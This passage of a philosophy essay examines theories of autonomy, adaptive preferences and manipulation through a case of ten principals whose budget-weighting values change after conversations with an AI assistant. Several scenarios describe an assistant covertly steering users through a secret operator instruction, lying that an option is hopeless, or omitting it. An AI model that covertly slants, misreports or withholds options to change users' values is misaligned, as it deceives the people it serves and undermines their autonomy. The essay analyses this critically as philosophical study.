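If these tests are conditions that every value must meet, somebody has to establish that each principal meets them. Quante thinks this is the wrong approach. He first objects to Christman's use of alienation, which comes in degrees. Christman sometimes writes of deep alienation, which leaves a person unable to present even a minimally settled sense of herself to others. If only this disqualifies a value, the test is too weak, because a person can lack autonomy without being that alienated. If milder alienation also disqualifies a value, the test is about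 as demanding as the wholehearted identification that Christman rejected. Quante adds that judging one of your own traits harshly is an exercise of autonomy and doesn't by itself show that you lack it.

He also asks what standard an outsider should use to imagine how someone would react to the history of her value. The outsider could use that person's actual psychology, but if something has gone wrong with it, the imagined reaction will go wrong too. General assumptions about how people react are another option, but the result may then have little to do with her.

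Quante proposes instead that we treat people as autonomous by default. We assume that a person meets the conditions for autonomy unless someone has sufficient reason to doubt it in a particular case, and then we investigate that case. Philosophers can identify many kinds of challenge, but they can't be certain they have found them all. Quante thinks respect for people's autonomy rests on trust and doesn't have to wait for a complete list.

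This partly answers the worry that a historical account would require searching everyone's past. Nobody would investigate the original housing supporters, or the principal who heard open argument, without specific evidence, such as a copy of the secret instruction. The fact that someone changed her mind after talking to an AI should not be enough, because then everyone who did so would be under suspicion.

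The default is riskier for other people in a shared budget than in private life. Quante worries that demanding theories of autonomy encourage paternalism. When someone wrongly trusts a patient's judgement about her own treatment, the patient usually bears most of the harm, but when the principals wrongly trust a convert, the two remaining forest supporters lose money for their cause. If an operator deletes his instructions, they also have nothing to base a challenge on. They could reasonably ask for a rule, adopted before anyone changes sides, requiring operators to keep their instructions and produce them on request.

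### Three people who come to love jazz

Tan and colleagues take their distinction between legitimate and illegitimate value change from Nora Ammann, who applies the idea of a good or bad history to AI. In the 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that people's values are malleable and that AI systems increasingly affect how those values change. Ammann concludes that an aligned AI should not cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones.

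Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it can describe how a government gained power, whatever its policies. One reason to judge a change of values by how it happened is that the change also alters the person's standards for judging it, so it is unclear whose standards should decide whether it was good. Ammann proposes judging the change by how far the person determined the process herself, especially whether she could still slow, halt or redirect it.

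Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz.

- Daniel, the aspirant, goes to a concert with a friend and falls asleep out of boredom. But he has an inkling that he is missing something valuable, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves jazz as much as his friend does.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz. The cult uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it.
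- Finley has no particular view of jazz, but a recommender system, the software that selects what a platform shows each user, supplies a lot of videos about its joys. Within a few weeks Finley is obsessed.

Daniel's change is legitimate because he undertook it freely and could have stopped at any point. But he couldn't yet appreciate what was good about jazz, so it is unclear what reason he had to begin. Ammann answers with the philosopher Agnes Callard's idea of a proleptic reason, which rests on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Daniel's vague sense that jazz had something good in it gave him a reason to listen, and listening gradually gave him a better reason. If Callard is right, a person can deliberately acquire a new value for a reason.

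Elsa's change is illegitimate. Even if she freely chose to attend the first few meetings, the cult's methods largely took away her control over what followed. Finley's case is harder to judge. Finley could presumably have closed the app, but didn't start with even a vague sense that jazz was worth exploring. The company's financial interests probably shaped the recommendations more than any concern for broadening Finley's experience did. Such platforms can also encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to reflect on a habit or change it. Ammann thinks these facts make Finley's change less legitimate, but not as bad as Elsa's, and treats the case as mixed.

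Ammann describes the proposal as a starting point and says that self-determination isn't all there is to legitimacy. The account still needs work on parenting and education, which are difficult cases because children can't stop or redirect much of what forms their values. Adults also have reasons to give up control. Someone might sign up for a treatment programme because she can't leave halfway through, and a patient who chooses to take an antidepressant may find her outlook changing in ways she didn't foresee. Pressing a button that would instantly make everyone peaceful would be illegitimate on this account, however good the results, so anyone who adopts the account has to accept some losses of this kind.

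### Testing the four converts

The table applies Christman's 1991 test, his 2009 test, Mele's 1995 condition and Ammann's proposal, in that order, to the four new housing supporters.

| Route | Would they have resisted at the time? | Would they disown the value now? | Did it bypass their control, and are they stuck with it? | Could they halt or redirect the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open argument | No | No | Neither | Yes |
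| Concealed steering | Probably | Perhaps not | Partly bypassed, probably not stuck | Not effectively |
| Shrunken options | Unclear | Depends on how they learn the history | Perhaps bypassed, probably not stuck | Only partly |
| Delegated judgement | No | Probably not | He arranged any bypassing | Yes, at least at first |

Open argument passes every test. Unlike Daniel, the principal may not have expected to end up favoring housing, but she controlled the inquiry throughout and could have stopped at any time.

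The tests disagree most about concealed steering. The man would probably have resisted if he had noticed the secret instruction, so he fails Christman's 1991 test. He also fails Ammann's, because he couldn't correct a bias he didn't know about, even though he could have ended the conversation at any time. Under Christman's 2009 test, his vote counts if knowing about the instruction wouldn't alienate him from his concern for housing. That is still stricter than relying on present endorsement, because the result depends on how he would react to the instruction, even if nobody ever tells him about it.

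Mele's condition is the most lenient. The instruction slanted what the man read, but he still read and thought about the material, so the instruction only partly bypassed his capacities. If he would go back to favoring forests on learning the truth, he isn't stuck with the new value. And if he already cared about people without homes, the second exception may apply. Mele designed the condition for overnight brainwashing, and it would rarely exclude a value that someone acquired by talking to a chatbot. He offers it as one way of losing autonomy over a value and doesn't say that it is the only one. For setting weights, requiring that the person be stuck with the value seems to be a mistake, because an operator only needs the conversion to last until the AI has spent the money.

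The principal whose options shrank is more like Finley. She could have closed the assistant or asked it about something else, but she noticed little that she might want to stop. If she had noticed her interest in forests fading, she might have resisted or thought it sensible to move on. The result of the 2009 test depends heavily on what counts as an adequate description of her history. She may be content to hear that she gradually accepted the loss of the forests, but feel quite differently on hearing that an assistant kept calling them unattainable when they weren't.

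Delegated judgement is a hard case because the man seems to pass every test while doing very little of the judging himself. Nobody deceived him, and he knew that he was adopting the assistant's answers. If this bypassed his judgement, he arranged for that to happen, so Mele's first exception applies. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman gives a general defence of people like him. For any way of forming desires that supposedly destroys autonomy, Christman argues, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form her choices that way. He sees no reason to call her non-autonomous because her means of getting what she wants are unconventional.

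This is a good defence of the decision to delegate, but a less convincing defence of the resulting value. Daniel also relied on someone else, the friend who took him to the concert, but he kept listening until he could appreciate the music for himself. The principal who delegated may have good reasons to trust the assistant without having even a dim sense of why housing matters more than forests. He can stop the process whenever he likes, but he is unlikely to notice when he should, because he isn't assessing the answers.

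Alice is a helpful comparison because her free choice at the beginning didn't guarantee that she would stay in control. Weimer considers a version in which she decides to reconsider her addiction only if her husband asks her to. That may be wise, since she doesn't trust her judgement while taking heroin. But if she learned that he had become addicted too, or that he planned to use her addiction against her in a custody battle, she would need to be able to rethink the arrangement.

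Suppose someone shows the principal who delegated the question to an AI assistant that it favours forests when he words the question differently, or that its developer owns a building firm. There is a good case for counting his vote if he can understand this and decide for himself whether to keep relying on the assistant, even if he does keep relying on it. The case is much weaker if he can only ask the assistant whether he should be worried and adopt its answer.

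## The view that values fitted to shrunken options are suspect

The tests of Christman, Mele and Ammann were least conclusive for the principal whose options shrank. She heard many times that the forests were a lost cause, and eventually stopped wanting to save them. The literature on cases like hers goes back to *Sour Grapes* (1983), in which the social theorist Jon Elster argued that a preference is suspect when it has shrunk to fit what a person believes she can have.

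### The fox and the grapes

Elster's title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. The fox has learned nothing about how the grapes taste. He no longer wants them because he believes he can't have them. Elster called this adaptive preference formation. He thought it damaged autonomy as well as rationality, and that it typically happens without the person being aware of it.

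Unlike the fox, some people lose an option without coming to value it less. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She discovers that she lacks the talent to compose and takes up philosophy. If nothing else has changed, her preferences are the same as before, and she has taken the best remaining option. Her preference has adapted only if she now ranks philosophy above music and would choose it even if she suddenly gained the talent to compose. A preference also hasn't adapted just because an option has become harder or riskier to get. A fox who decides that the grapes aren't worth a dangerous climb can still think they are delicious.

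The principal has changed more than the teenager who settles for philosophy, because the principal would now choose housing even if the forest could be saved.

Enoch's objection is partly that people who adapt their preferences to shrunken options are often responding to the wrong kind of reason, which makes those preferences irrational to that extent. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, the money is a reason to have the belief, but it has no bearing on how many stars there are. Similarly, the pain of wanting something you can't have is a reason to stop wanting it, but it doesn't make the thing any less worth having. Enoch also thinks that people may be wise to adapt, and that the irrationality doesn't make the preferences any less their own. If he is right, bad reasoning alone can't disqualify the principal's new value.

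### Changing one's wants on purpose

Elster accepted that people may adjust their wants to what is possible. Someone who knows her limits and deliberately cultivates wants she can satisfy is doing what he called character planning, which he thought compatible with autonomy. The fox would be planning his character if he admitted that the grapes were out of reach and taught himself to enjoy blackberries. In both versions of the story, though, a belief about what is available changes what the fox wants. Colburn finds in Elster's work three explanations of the difference between them and thinks none succeeds.

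One difference Elster draws between adaptation and character planning is that adaptation is a "purely causal process", while people plan their characters through conscious strategies. But conscious strategies also have causes and effects, so this can't be the difference unless planners escape physical causation, which Elster doesn't argue.

Elster also contrasts unconscious adaptation with conscious planning. Colburn thinks this contrast is closer to the truth but would make too many preferences suspect. People don't usually make themselves hungry or sleepy on purpose, and most of their preferences form without their noticing. Very few principals could show that they consciously cultivated their concern for forests or housing.

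Elster's remaining suggestion is that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, shape a planned character. This would tie his account to Frankfurt's and Dworkin's. Colburn gives a counterexample to each half of the suggestion. Friedman's obedient wife has a meta-preference for obedience, but she may have acquired it because her society offered so little to an independent-minded woman. Her ideal would then itself be a case of sour grapes, yet Elster would have to call it character planning when that ideal suppressed her reluctance to wash the dishes. In the other counterexample, someone who is always hungry deliberately learns to like cheap food so that she can eat more. Her appetite drives the change, but she is plainly planning.

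These difficulties stem from the lack of a definition of autonomy. Elster treated autonomy as "a mere residual", meaning what is left after setting aside the desires that irrational mechanisms have shaped. Colburn points out that this is circular. We can't explain what is wrong with adaptation by saying it undermines autonomy if all we know about autonomy is that it excludes adaptation and a few similar processes.

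### Explanations that work only while hidden

Colburn therefore starts by defining autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. A person decides for herself that something is valuable only if she is disposed to judge it valuable on reflection, whether or not she ever reflects on it, and her reflection must be independent. Dworkin could only list influences that destroy independence, such as hypnosis. Colburn thinks that in all these cases the explanation of why the person holds her value is necessarily hidden from her, in the sense that it would stop being the explanation if she knew it.

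He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and some viewers go out at the interval wanting ice cream. They think they want it because it is nice, but they want it because of the frames. If they learn about the frames, they may find that they have reasons of their own for wanting ice cream, and those reasons then explain their desire. Or they may disown the desire and be left with an unwanted craving. They can't go on sincerely wanting ice cream just because the management flashed pictures at them.

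Normally, other people's explanation of why a person holds her values includes her own explanation. If someone plays the harp because she thinks it worth playing well, her friends will explain her hobby in the same way. But when a cult has brainwashed a recruit, outsiders disregard her claim that she saw the truth, because it doesn't explain why she joined. Colburn thinks someone in this position isn't deciding for herself.

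This condition is narrower than Elster's, because many causes that we happen not to know about would survive discovery. A forest supporter may never have realised that she loves forests because of childhood holidays in one. She could find this out and go on loving them for the same reason. The fox can't do the equivalent. He rejects the grapes because he thinks they are sour, and he couldn't go on thinking so if he saw that his only ground was that they were out of reach. The fox who switched to blackberries can say exactly why he did it and carry on. So Colburn gets the distinction that Elster wanted. (He calls the fault covert influence, a phrase that theorists of manipulation use more loosely, for influence that is merely hard to notice.)

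Character planning can use methods that are hidden from the person who chooses it. Colburn considers someone who fails to change her tastes by her own efforts and turns to an expert in covert preference change. She made that decision openly, even if she doesn't know what the expert will do. A campaigner who asked an assistant to help her stop grieving for a burned forest would be in a similar position, but the principal whose options shrank never asked for such help.

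Whether she fails the test depends on why she really changed and whether she could accept that explanation. She is like the fox if she thinks forests were always overrated, when she actually changed because the assistant kept calling them hopeless. But she might instead say that she gave up on the forests because they seemed hopeless, and found that she cared more about something she could help with. If that is true, the explanation doesn't need to be hidden from her.

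A preference can also pass this test if the influence behind it was thorough enough. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, imagines a woman who gave up her dream of becoming a scientist because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her. If she rejects his view that science isn't for women, she can't keep her new plan once she learns what caused it, unless she has found other reasons for it. But if he persuaded her completely, she will say he was right even after learning what he did, so her preference has no hidden explanation. Begon thinks it obvious that she still isn't deciding for herself. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses Colburn's test alone, and Christman's 2009 test has the same weakness.

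### When somebody takes the grapes away

Enoch looks for the fault outside the person's mind. His main example is a woman in a highly conservative society where women commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this arrangement, approves of her preference, and has no rebellious desires. On Frankfurt's view, she is autonomous. Enoch argues that Christman's view also implies this if the oppression is deep enough, though Christman doubts that victims of oppression usually meet his conditions for autonomy.

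Enoch proposes that a preference is nonautonomous if an injustice towards the person played an appropriate part in causing it. The problem is therefore how the preference arose, rather than what the person wants. In a society where nobody expected it of her, a woman might go hungry for her husband out of pure love, and that could be her own choice. But if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one, the good one would still not be the person's own.

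In Enoch's version of the fable, the fox was entitled to the grapes and could easily have reached them, but Aesop took them away because he needed them gone for his story. If this fox stops wanting grapes, his new preference isn't autonomous. The original fox may have reasoned badly, but nobody wronged him, so his preference still counts as autonomous. Both foxes may have had the same thoughts, in which case Colburn's test can't distinguish them. Enoch distinguishes them because the wronged fox is no longer the author of his own story and is more like someone being used for another person's purposes.

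A lot depends on the word "appropriate". Suppose a kidnapper locks someone in a room for years with little in it except a piano, and the prisoner comes to love playing. The kidnapping caused this love, but its injustice has nothing to do with the music, so Enoch thinks the love is the prisoner's own. He admits he can't state the condition precisely. He also thinks autonomy comes in degrees, so a preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the more it contributed to the preference. A preference that would have formed anyway may still be autonomous. A person can also make a non-autonomous preference her own later, perhaps by understanding how she came to have it and then endorsing it.

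This criterion suits disputes among principals fairly well. Suppose an original housing supporter pays the operator to have the assistant say, falsely, that preservation is hopeless. In a similar case from Enoch, someone lies to a would-be composer about her prospects, she comes to prefer philosophy, and she then lets you take her musical instruments. He thinks her permission may lack its full force even if you weren't the one who lied. By the same reasoning, the other housing supporters would be benefiting from a vote that a wrong had produced, whether the liar was a principal, the operator or a stranger, and whether or not they knew about the lie.

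The wrong needn't involve a lie. Suppose the same housing supporter arranges for someone to fell the forest illegally, so that saving it really is impossible. The assistant accurately reports this, and the principal gradually loses interest in forests. Her new value is still suspect on Enoch's criterion, provided that the felling wronged her in particular. She has a good case that it did, because she was party to a bargain that gave that forest 60 per cent of the budget. A stranger who read about the felling in the newspaper would have a much weaker case.

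Enoch also makes a point about people whose values haven't changed. Someone who picks the best of a bad set of options has consented to that option over the others, but not to having only that set. For example, someone who still wants the forest but votes for housing because somebody has felled it hasn't accepted the felling.

One reason to respect a person's preference is that acting on it would express her own commitments. For Enoch, this reason weakens or disappears when the preference is tainted. He doesn't conclude that outsiders may override the preference, since her sovereignty may still protect it.

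Enoch accepts that applying the criterion requires a view about what is unjust. Ten people who can't agree about forests and housing may not agree about justice either. But they could agree on something much more limited, such as a rule against lying to one another about the options or having an assistant lie for them. Enoch similarly says that clear cases of injustice will often be enough to apply the criterion without a complete theory.

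### Injustices that leave a value intact

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, gives two kinds of counterexample. In one, a gay man in a severely homophobic society likes to solve his problems by himself. He can't stop the street attacks and police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time the collective work becomes part of what gives his life meaning. He would now rather defeat homophobia with his allies, even if he could do it alone. His preference adapted to the lack of an option, and oppression caused it, but Pettigrew hesitates to call it nonautonomous.

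The other counterexample is a society that believes men are naturally wise and so never corrects them, but raises girls roughly as many people today think good parents should. The men turn out badly, while the women develop sound moral values. The arrangement is unjust to the women because it treats them as less capable of running their own lives, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say that these values aren't their own.

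The ten principals could easily include someone similar, such as an original housing supporter who cares about housing because a landlord once evicted her unlawfully. Her preference isn't adaptive, since she wants the very thing she lost, but an injustice caused it, and she became interested because it was an injustice. If that disqualified her vote, people would lose their say on the very matters in which others had wronged them. Enoch could reply that the injustice didn't cause her concern in the appropriate way, or that she has since made the concern her own. Either reply may be right, but both rely on conditions that he leaves largely unexplained.

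Pettigrew also suspects that the criterion is circular. A society can be unjust partly because it leaves people's preferences unsatisfied, or satisfies only those that it has shaped in a bad way. Suppose a society makes women somewhat altruistic and men somewhat self-centred, then offers each group roles that suit them perfectly. Whether the society is unjust depends partly on whether these preferences are tainted, which depends on whether the society is unjust. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter. An AI that led its principals to want whatever it was about to provide would raise the same problem. The circularity is less of a problem when the injustice consists in breaking a definite rule, such as a rule against bribing the operator to lie, because whether somebody broke the rule doesn't depend on how satisfied the principals are with the result.

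Pettigrew has since asked why some values that people form under unjust pressure still seem to be their own. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he argues that it depends on how the values formed. He describes Holt, who has never wanted children but has one because of social penalties and pressure from a partner. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenthood. Imaginative play that once seemed dull and repetitive now seems to be part of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have another child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective, because Holt's new preference came from paying attention to parenthood itself.

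He contrasts Holt with two other people. One has become extremely self-denying because her family punished her whenever she wanted something for herself. The other agrees to risky surgery because everything in her society, from films to school lessons, has taught her that only a productive life is worth living. The threat of punishment left the first woman little room to decide what to value. The second had more room, but lacked the resources to use it, such as access to other ways of thinking.

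This helps with both the activist and the evicted tenant, who presumably paid close attention to what they came to care about. It also separates two changes in the principal whose options shrank. She lost interest in forests, and she came to care about housing. A misleading assistant may explain the first change without explaining the second. If she then spent months visiting hostels and talking to families, her concern for housing may be her own, much as Holt's love of parenthood is. If she cares about housing only because the assistant talked about little else, she is more like the patient.

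### Is adaptation the problem?

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples are problematic, it can't be because the preferences in them are adaptive. Everyday life gives this some support, since most people give up their childhood ambitions, often because they weren't good enough, and few people doubt that they can really love the jobs they end up with. If adaptation is harmless in a contented accountant who once wanted to be an astronaut, it can't be what is wrong with the hungry woman's preference.

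Colburn and Enoch can accept most of this. Both locate the fault in something that can occur with or without adaptation. The cinema audience fails Colburn's test even though ice cream was available all along, while a planner who adapted deliberately passes it. Enoch thinks the teenager's preference may be fully autonomous.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies to Dorsey by defending a middle position, that some adaptive preferences are irrational because people change the content of the reasons behind them. For example, someone who loved the forest for its wildness might still give wildness as her reason, but now mean only the trees on a new estate. This would be a fault in reasoning specific to adaptation, but it wouldn't show that anyone else had interfered with her values.

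*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) takes a more generous view. It argues that many supposedly irrational adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad. On this view, the principal's vote would count if she approves of her new concern for housing. But the hungry woman also approves of her preference, so this view won't satisfy anyone who finds Enoch's example convincing.

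### People who value their lives as they are

Calling a preference adaptive can also be disrespectful. Begon describes growing evidence that disabled people rate their own welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. Many people without disabilities find this so surprising that it has become known as the disability paradox. They can go on believing that disability is a tragedy by dismissing disabled people's satisfaction as an adaptation to terrible circumstances. This discounts the testimony of the people who know most about such lives, and whom others already tend to ignore. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes warns that misapplying the label can entrench existing biases. One could make a similar complaint on behalf of poor people about the economist Amartya Sen's well-known examples, which include a hopeless beggar who learns to take pleasure in small mercies.

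The complaint is especially pressing when votes are at stake. Suppose one of the original housing supporters uses a wheelchair, has never been able to enter the forest because it has no suitable path, and says she doesn't miss it. A forest supporter who had read Elster might ask the others to set her vote aside. Enoch's criterion would support the request if the lack of a path is an injustice, so other people could challenge more of someone's values the more they had wronged her.

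Enoch denies that his view is insulting. He argues that the fault lies in the person's situation, not in her, and that a philosopher can conclude that her preference is nonautonomous without announcing it to anyone. The first point is fair, but the second doesn't help here, because refusing to count someone's vote is an announcement, and it also affects where money goes.

Begon keeps the concept, because taking everyone's contentment at face value would hide the mistreatment of people who don't complain. But Begon thinks a preference can be reliable for one purpose and unreliable for another. For example, a disabled person who keeps meeting prejudice from employers may consciously decide to care less about work and more about friends and hobbies. Her new preference may be a good guide to what would benefit her now, but it doesn't show that she had a fair chance of a job. Begon calls such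 a preference rational but nonautonomous, because employers wrongly limited her options. If Begon is right, the deliberate character planning that Elster and Colburn approve of isn't always autonomous.

The main remedy is to provide the missing options and to work out with the people affected what those should be. Sometimes people will also need help seeing why an option might be worth having. On this approach, the wheelchair user should get a path, or at least a serious offer of one, and keep her vote in the meantime. If she tries the path and still doesn't care for forests, there seems to be no reason left to suspect her preference.

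The same approach suggests a practical way to check converts' new values. Begon reports Serene Khader's view that adaptive preferences are ones that would disappear if people had better conditions or information. Someone could show the principal that preservation is possible and give her time to get used to the idea. If she goes back to supporting forests, nobody has to overrule her. If she doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because her concern for housing may be her own or may be an adaptation that can no longer be reversed.

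### An option that is gone, only said to be gone, or never mentioned

Suppose a storm has flattened the forest and an assistant truthfully tells its user so. She loses interest in forests and comes to care about housing for its own sake. On Enoch's criterion, nothing is wrong with her new value, because nobody has wronged her. She fails Colburn's test if she convinces herself that the forest was never worth much, even though the assistant was honest, but passes if she knowingly turns to something she can still help with. That failure seems a poor reason to discount her vote, because the remaining forest supporters can hardly object to an assistant that told her the truth.

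Now suppose that the forest is still standing and the assistant says it is beyond saving. If the operator arranged for the assistant to lie, that is a clear injustice, and the new value is suspect on Enoch's criterion to the extent that the lie caused it. The case is less clear if the assistant made a mistake, because whether the mistake wrongs the user depends on how much care the developer owes her. But Enoch allows that a false belief can make a preference less autonomous even without an injustice.

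Colburn's test is hard to apply to a false report. A person can't keep believing something because of a report she knows is false, so the report seems to be an explanation that works only while it is hidden from her. But the same is true of every mistake, including her own misreading of a map, and it would be odd if every value that grew out of an undetected mistake lacked independence. Colburn could avoid this by treating the person's belief about the forest as the explanation, since she knows she has it. But then her value would count as independent despite the lie, unless she also deceived herself as the fox does. Neither reading distinguishes a lie from an honest mistake, and the other principals are likely to care most about that distinction.

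Finally, suppose the assistant lists what the budget could pay for and leaves out the forest. The user doesn't come to believe that preservation is unattainable, so her situation differs slightly from the fox's. The forest stops coming up, and her interest in it fades. She may well pass Colburn's test, because an omission can have this effect without being hidden. People who know they are choosing from a shortlist can still lose interest in whatever isn't on it. She fails only if the omission affects her because she thinks the list is complete.

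Enoch would ask whether she was entitled to hear about the forest. An assistant doesn't wrong its users just by being brief, since every answer leaves something out. But a principal who asks what a shared budget could do is surely entitled to hear about the cause that receives 60 per cent of it. An operator who tells the assistant not to mention that cause therefore wrongs her, and her new value is tainted in much the same way as if the operator had told the assistant to lie.

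In one respect she is worse off than someone who hears a lie, because she has no claim to check. She is like the surgery patient in the Blog of the APA article, who never came across another way of thinking about her life. Omissions are also harder to prove. A false statement appears in the record of a conversation, but finding an omission would require comparing what the assistant told her with what it told the other nine.

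## The view that manipulated values do not count

Most people would call it manipulation to tell a principal that the forests are beyond saving when they aren't, or to order an assistant never to mention them. This suggests a rule that all ten principals might accept, which is that a change in a person's values changes the weights unless somebody manipulated the person into it. The rule doesn't favor forests or housing, and applying it means looking at what other people did, which is less intrusive than asking whether a principal's values are really her own.

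To apply the rule, the principals would have to agree on what manipulation is, and philosophers haven't managed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, gives the example of Irving, who has run out of arguments for getting Tonya to do what he wants. He might charm her, exaggerate the benefits, make her feel guilty, nag, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement. None of these is as drastic as the overnight implanting of values in Mele's stories, but all of them could reasonably count as manipulation, and it is hard to say what they have in common.

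### Getting around someone's reason

A popular answer is that manipulation bypasses a person's rational agency. Taken literally, this means that the influence works without any input from deliberation, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. That requirement is too strict, because Tonya can keep deliberating through everything Irving does, and the man with the rigged assistant read what it gave him and thought it over.

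Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation gets around a person's awareness. They define it as hidden influence, which the person isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. Concealed steering fits this definition. The definition also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, since people who argue or make threats usually do so openly. The philosopher Alan Strudler similarly says that manipulation works only because its target is unaware of it, which is close to Colburn's hidden-explanation test.

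But plenty of manipulation is open. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels, though she may know what he is doing. In a nastier case, from Moti Gorin, someone competing for a promotion tries to make a recovering alcoholic relapse by drinking in front of her and praising alcohol, without hiding why.

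Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation once the target noticed it. Whether a car salesman manipulated his customer would then depend on how alert the customer was, or on luck. Governments might also find it easier to tell the public to be more alert than to restrain the manipulators.

These are good objections to a definition of what manipulators do, but they matter less for setting weights, where the issue is what happened to the principal. Suppose the man had found the secret instruction halfway through and made allowances for it. The operator's conduct would be just as bad, but we would have more reason to trust the man's conversion.

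Joseph Raz offered a broader idea, that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On one reading, manipulators introduce non-rational influences into someone's deliberation. That covers guilt trips, but also much that seems innocent. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking can move a smoker without telling him anything new, and the Golden Rule works partly by getting people to imagine how an action would feel to someone else. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives the examples of smiling at a clerk and dressing smartly for a job interview.

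The principal who followed the open argument may have been similarly moved by a description of a family living in a car. If that disqualified her new value, few people's moral convictions would count. If we say instead that being moved by real suffering is a way of responding to reasons, we still need to know which emotional appeals are acceptable, which is close to the question the definition was meant to answer.

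### Bad reasons, pressure and carelessness

In *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, Renzo (2021) argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to reasons by using that person's own ability to deliberate. The manipulator aims to get people either to fail to do what they have reason to do or to do it for the wrong reasons. When Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy painting a fence, for example, his friends decide for themselves that they want to paint it. Renzo rejects the idea that manipulation is bypassing someone's deliberation, since hitting someone on the head would do that without manipulating them.

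This account fits the man with the rigged assistant well. The more conscientiously he studied the material, the more the operator's selection affected him. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that accounts of this type have difficulty saying which reasons count. That is a problem here because forest supporters and housing supporters disagree about what people have most reason to support. The principals could avoid this problem by considering only reasons for belief. They can agree that someone who hides half the evidence interferes with a person's efforts to get the facts right, even if they disagree about what the facts favour.

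Noggle's early account, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), avoids the problem in another way. He held that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it dwells on something of little relevance. Critics call this the trickery account, and its model manipulator is Iago, who tricks Othello into groundless jealousy. The relevant ideal is the ideal as the manipulator sees it, so nobody has to establish whether forests deserve more attention than housing. On this account, the operator manipulated the man by arranging for him to hear about only one while thinking he should hear about both.

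This standard wrongly clears fanatics of manipulation. An operator who sincerely believes that forests deserve no attention isn't trying to make anyone's attention fall short of an ideal he accepts. Some philosophers therefore prefer an objective standard, but that would bring back the disagreement among the principals.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't require trickery either. A husband who says he will hurt himself unless his wife eats his cooking isn't trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Cases like this have led others to think of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an early example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms with him.

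Pressure threatens a negotiated target less than trickery does, because it usually changes what people do but not what they value. A principal who votes for housing to stop an assistant nagging her still prefers forests, and she will say so if asked in private. Years of pressure can change values too, as they did for Pettigrew's self-denying woman, but none of the four converts experienced anything like that.

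Some manipulation looks like trickery and some looks like pressure, so several philosophers say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. This covers the examples but doesn't explain why both count as manipulation. In a 2025 book, Noggle suggests that both induce mistakes. Trickery leads people into faulty beliefs and feelings, while pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement.

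On Klenk's account, a person manipulates someone if he tries to get her to do, think or feel something by some method, and doesn't care whether the method would reveal to her any reasons there are for doing so. The salesman, the father and the husband all fit this definition because they use whatever works, and would use it even if it revealed no reasons at all. The definition doesn't imply that manipulation is wrong, and Klenk suspects that it is often permissible, for example when parents deal with small children.

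One of Klenk's examples is especially useful for the ten principals. A politician who cares nothing about the environment notices that voters do, so she gives them good arguments for protecting it and they elect her. Klenk counts this as manipulation. He would presumably say the same of an operator who has no interest in homelessness but has an assistant present excellent arguments for housing purely to win votes. Yet someone who checked those arguments and accepted them would have as good a claim to her new value as if she had found them in a library. So manipulative conduct doesn't always produce a manipulated value. Klenk says that his definition covers only what it is to manipulate, and that being manipulated needs a separate account.

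The legal scholar Cass Sunstein focuses on how the influence treats its target. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This definition is easy to understand and covers most of the examples, including open guilt trips, but the word "respect" leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever applies it. Sunstein's earlier version described manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage that capacity. Klenk objected that people often have good reasons for unreflective thoughts and feelings, and that appealing to those needn't be manipulative.

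Sunstein doubts that any precise definition would capture the everyday concept of manipulation, but thinks an approximate one is enough for a legal right against the worst kinds. Cohen goes further and denies that there is a definition. He thinks cases of manipulation resemble one another to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. In light of this dispute, Barnhill suggests that when people complain of manipulation, we identify the feature that bothers them and ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. The ten principals could follow this advice by writing rules against secret instructions and false claims about the options, without using the word "manipulation".

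An operator might argue that some slant is inevitable because an assistant has to mention something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges, which are subtle influences on how people choose. Passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door to make him late for his interview.

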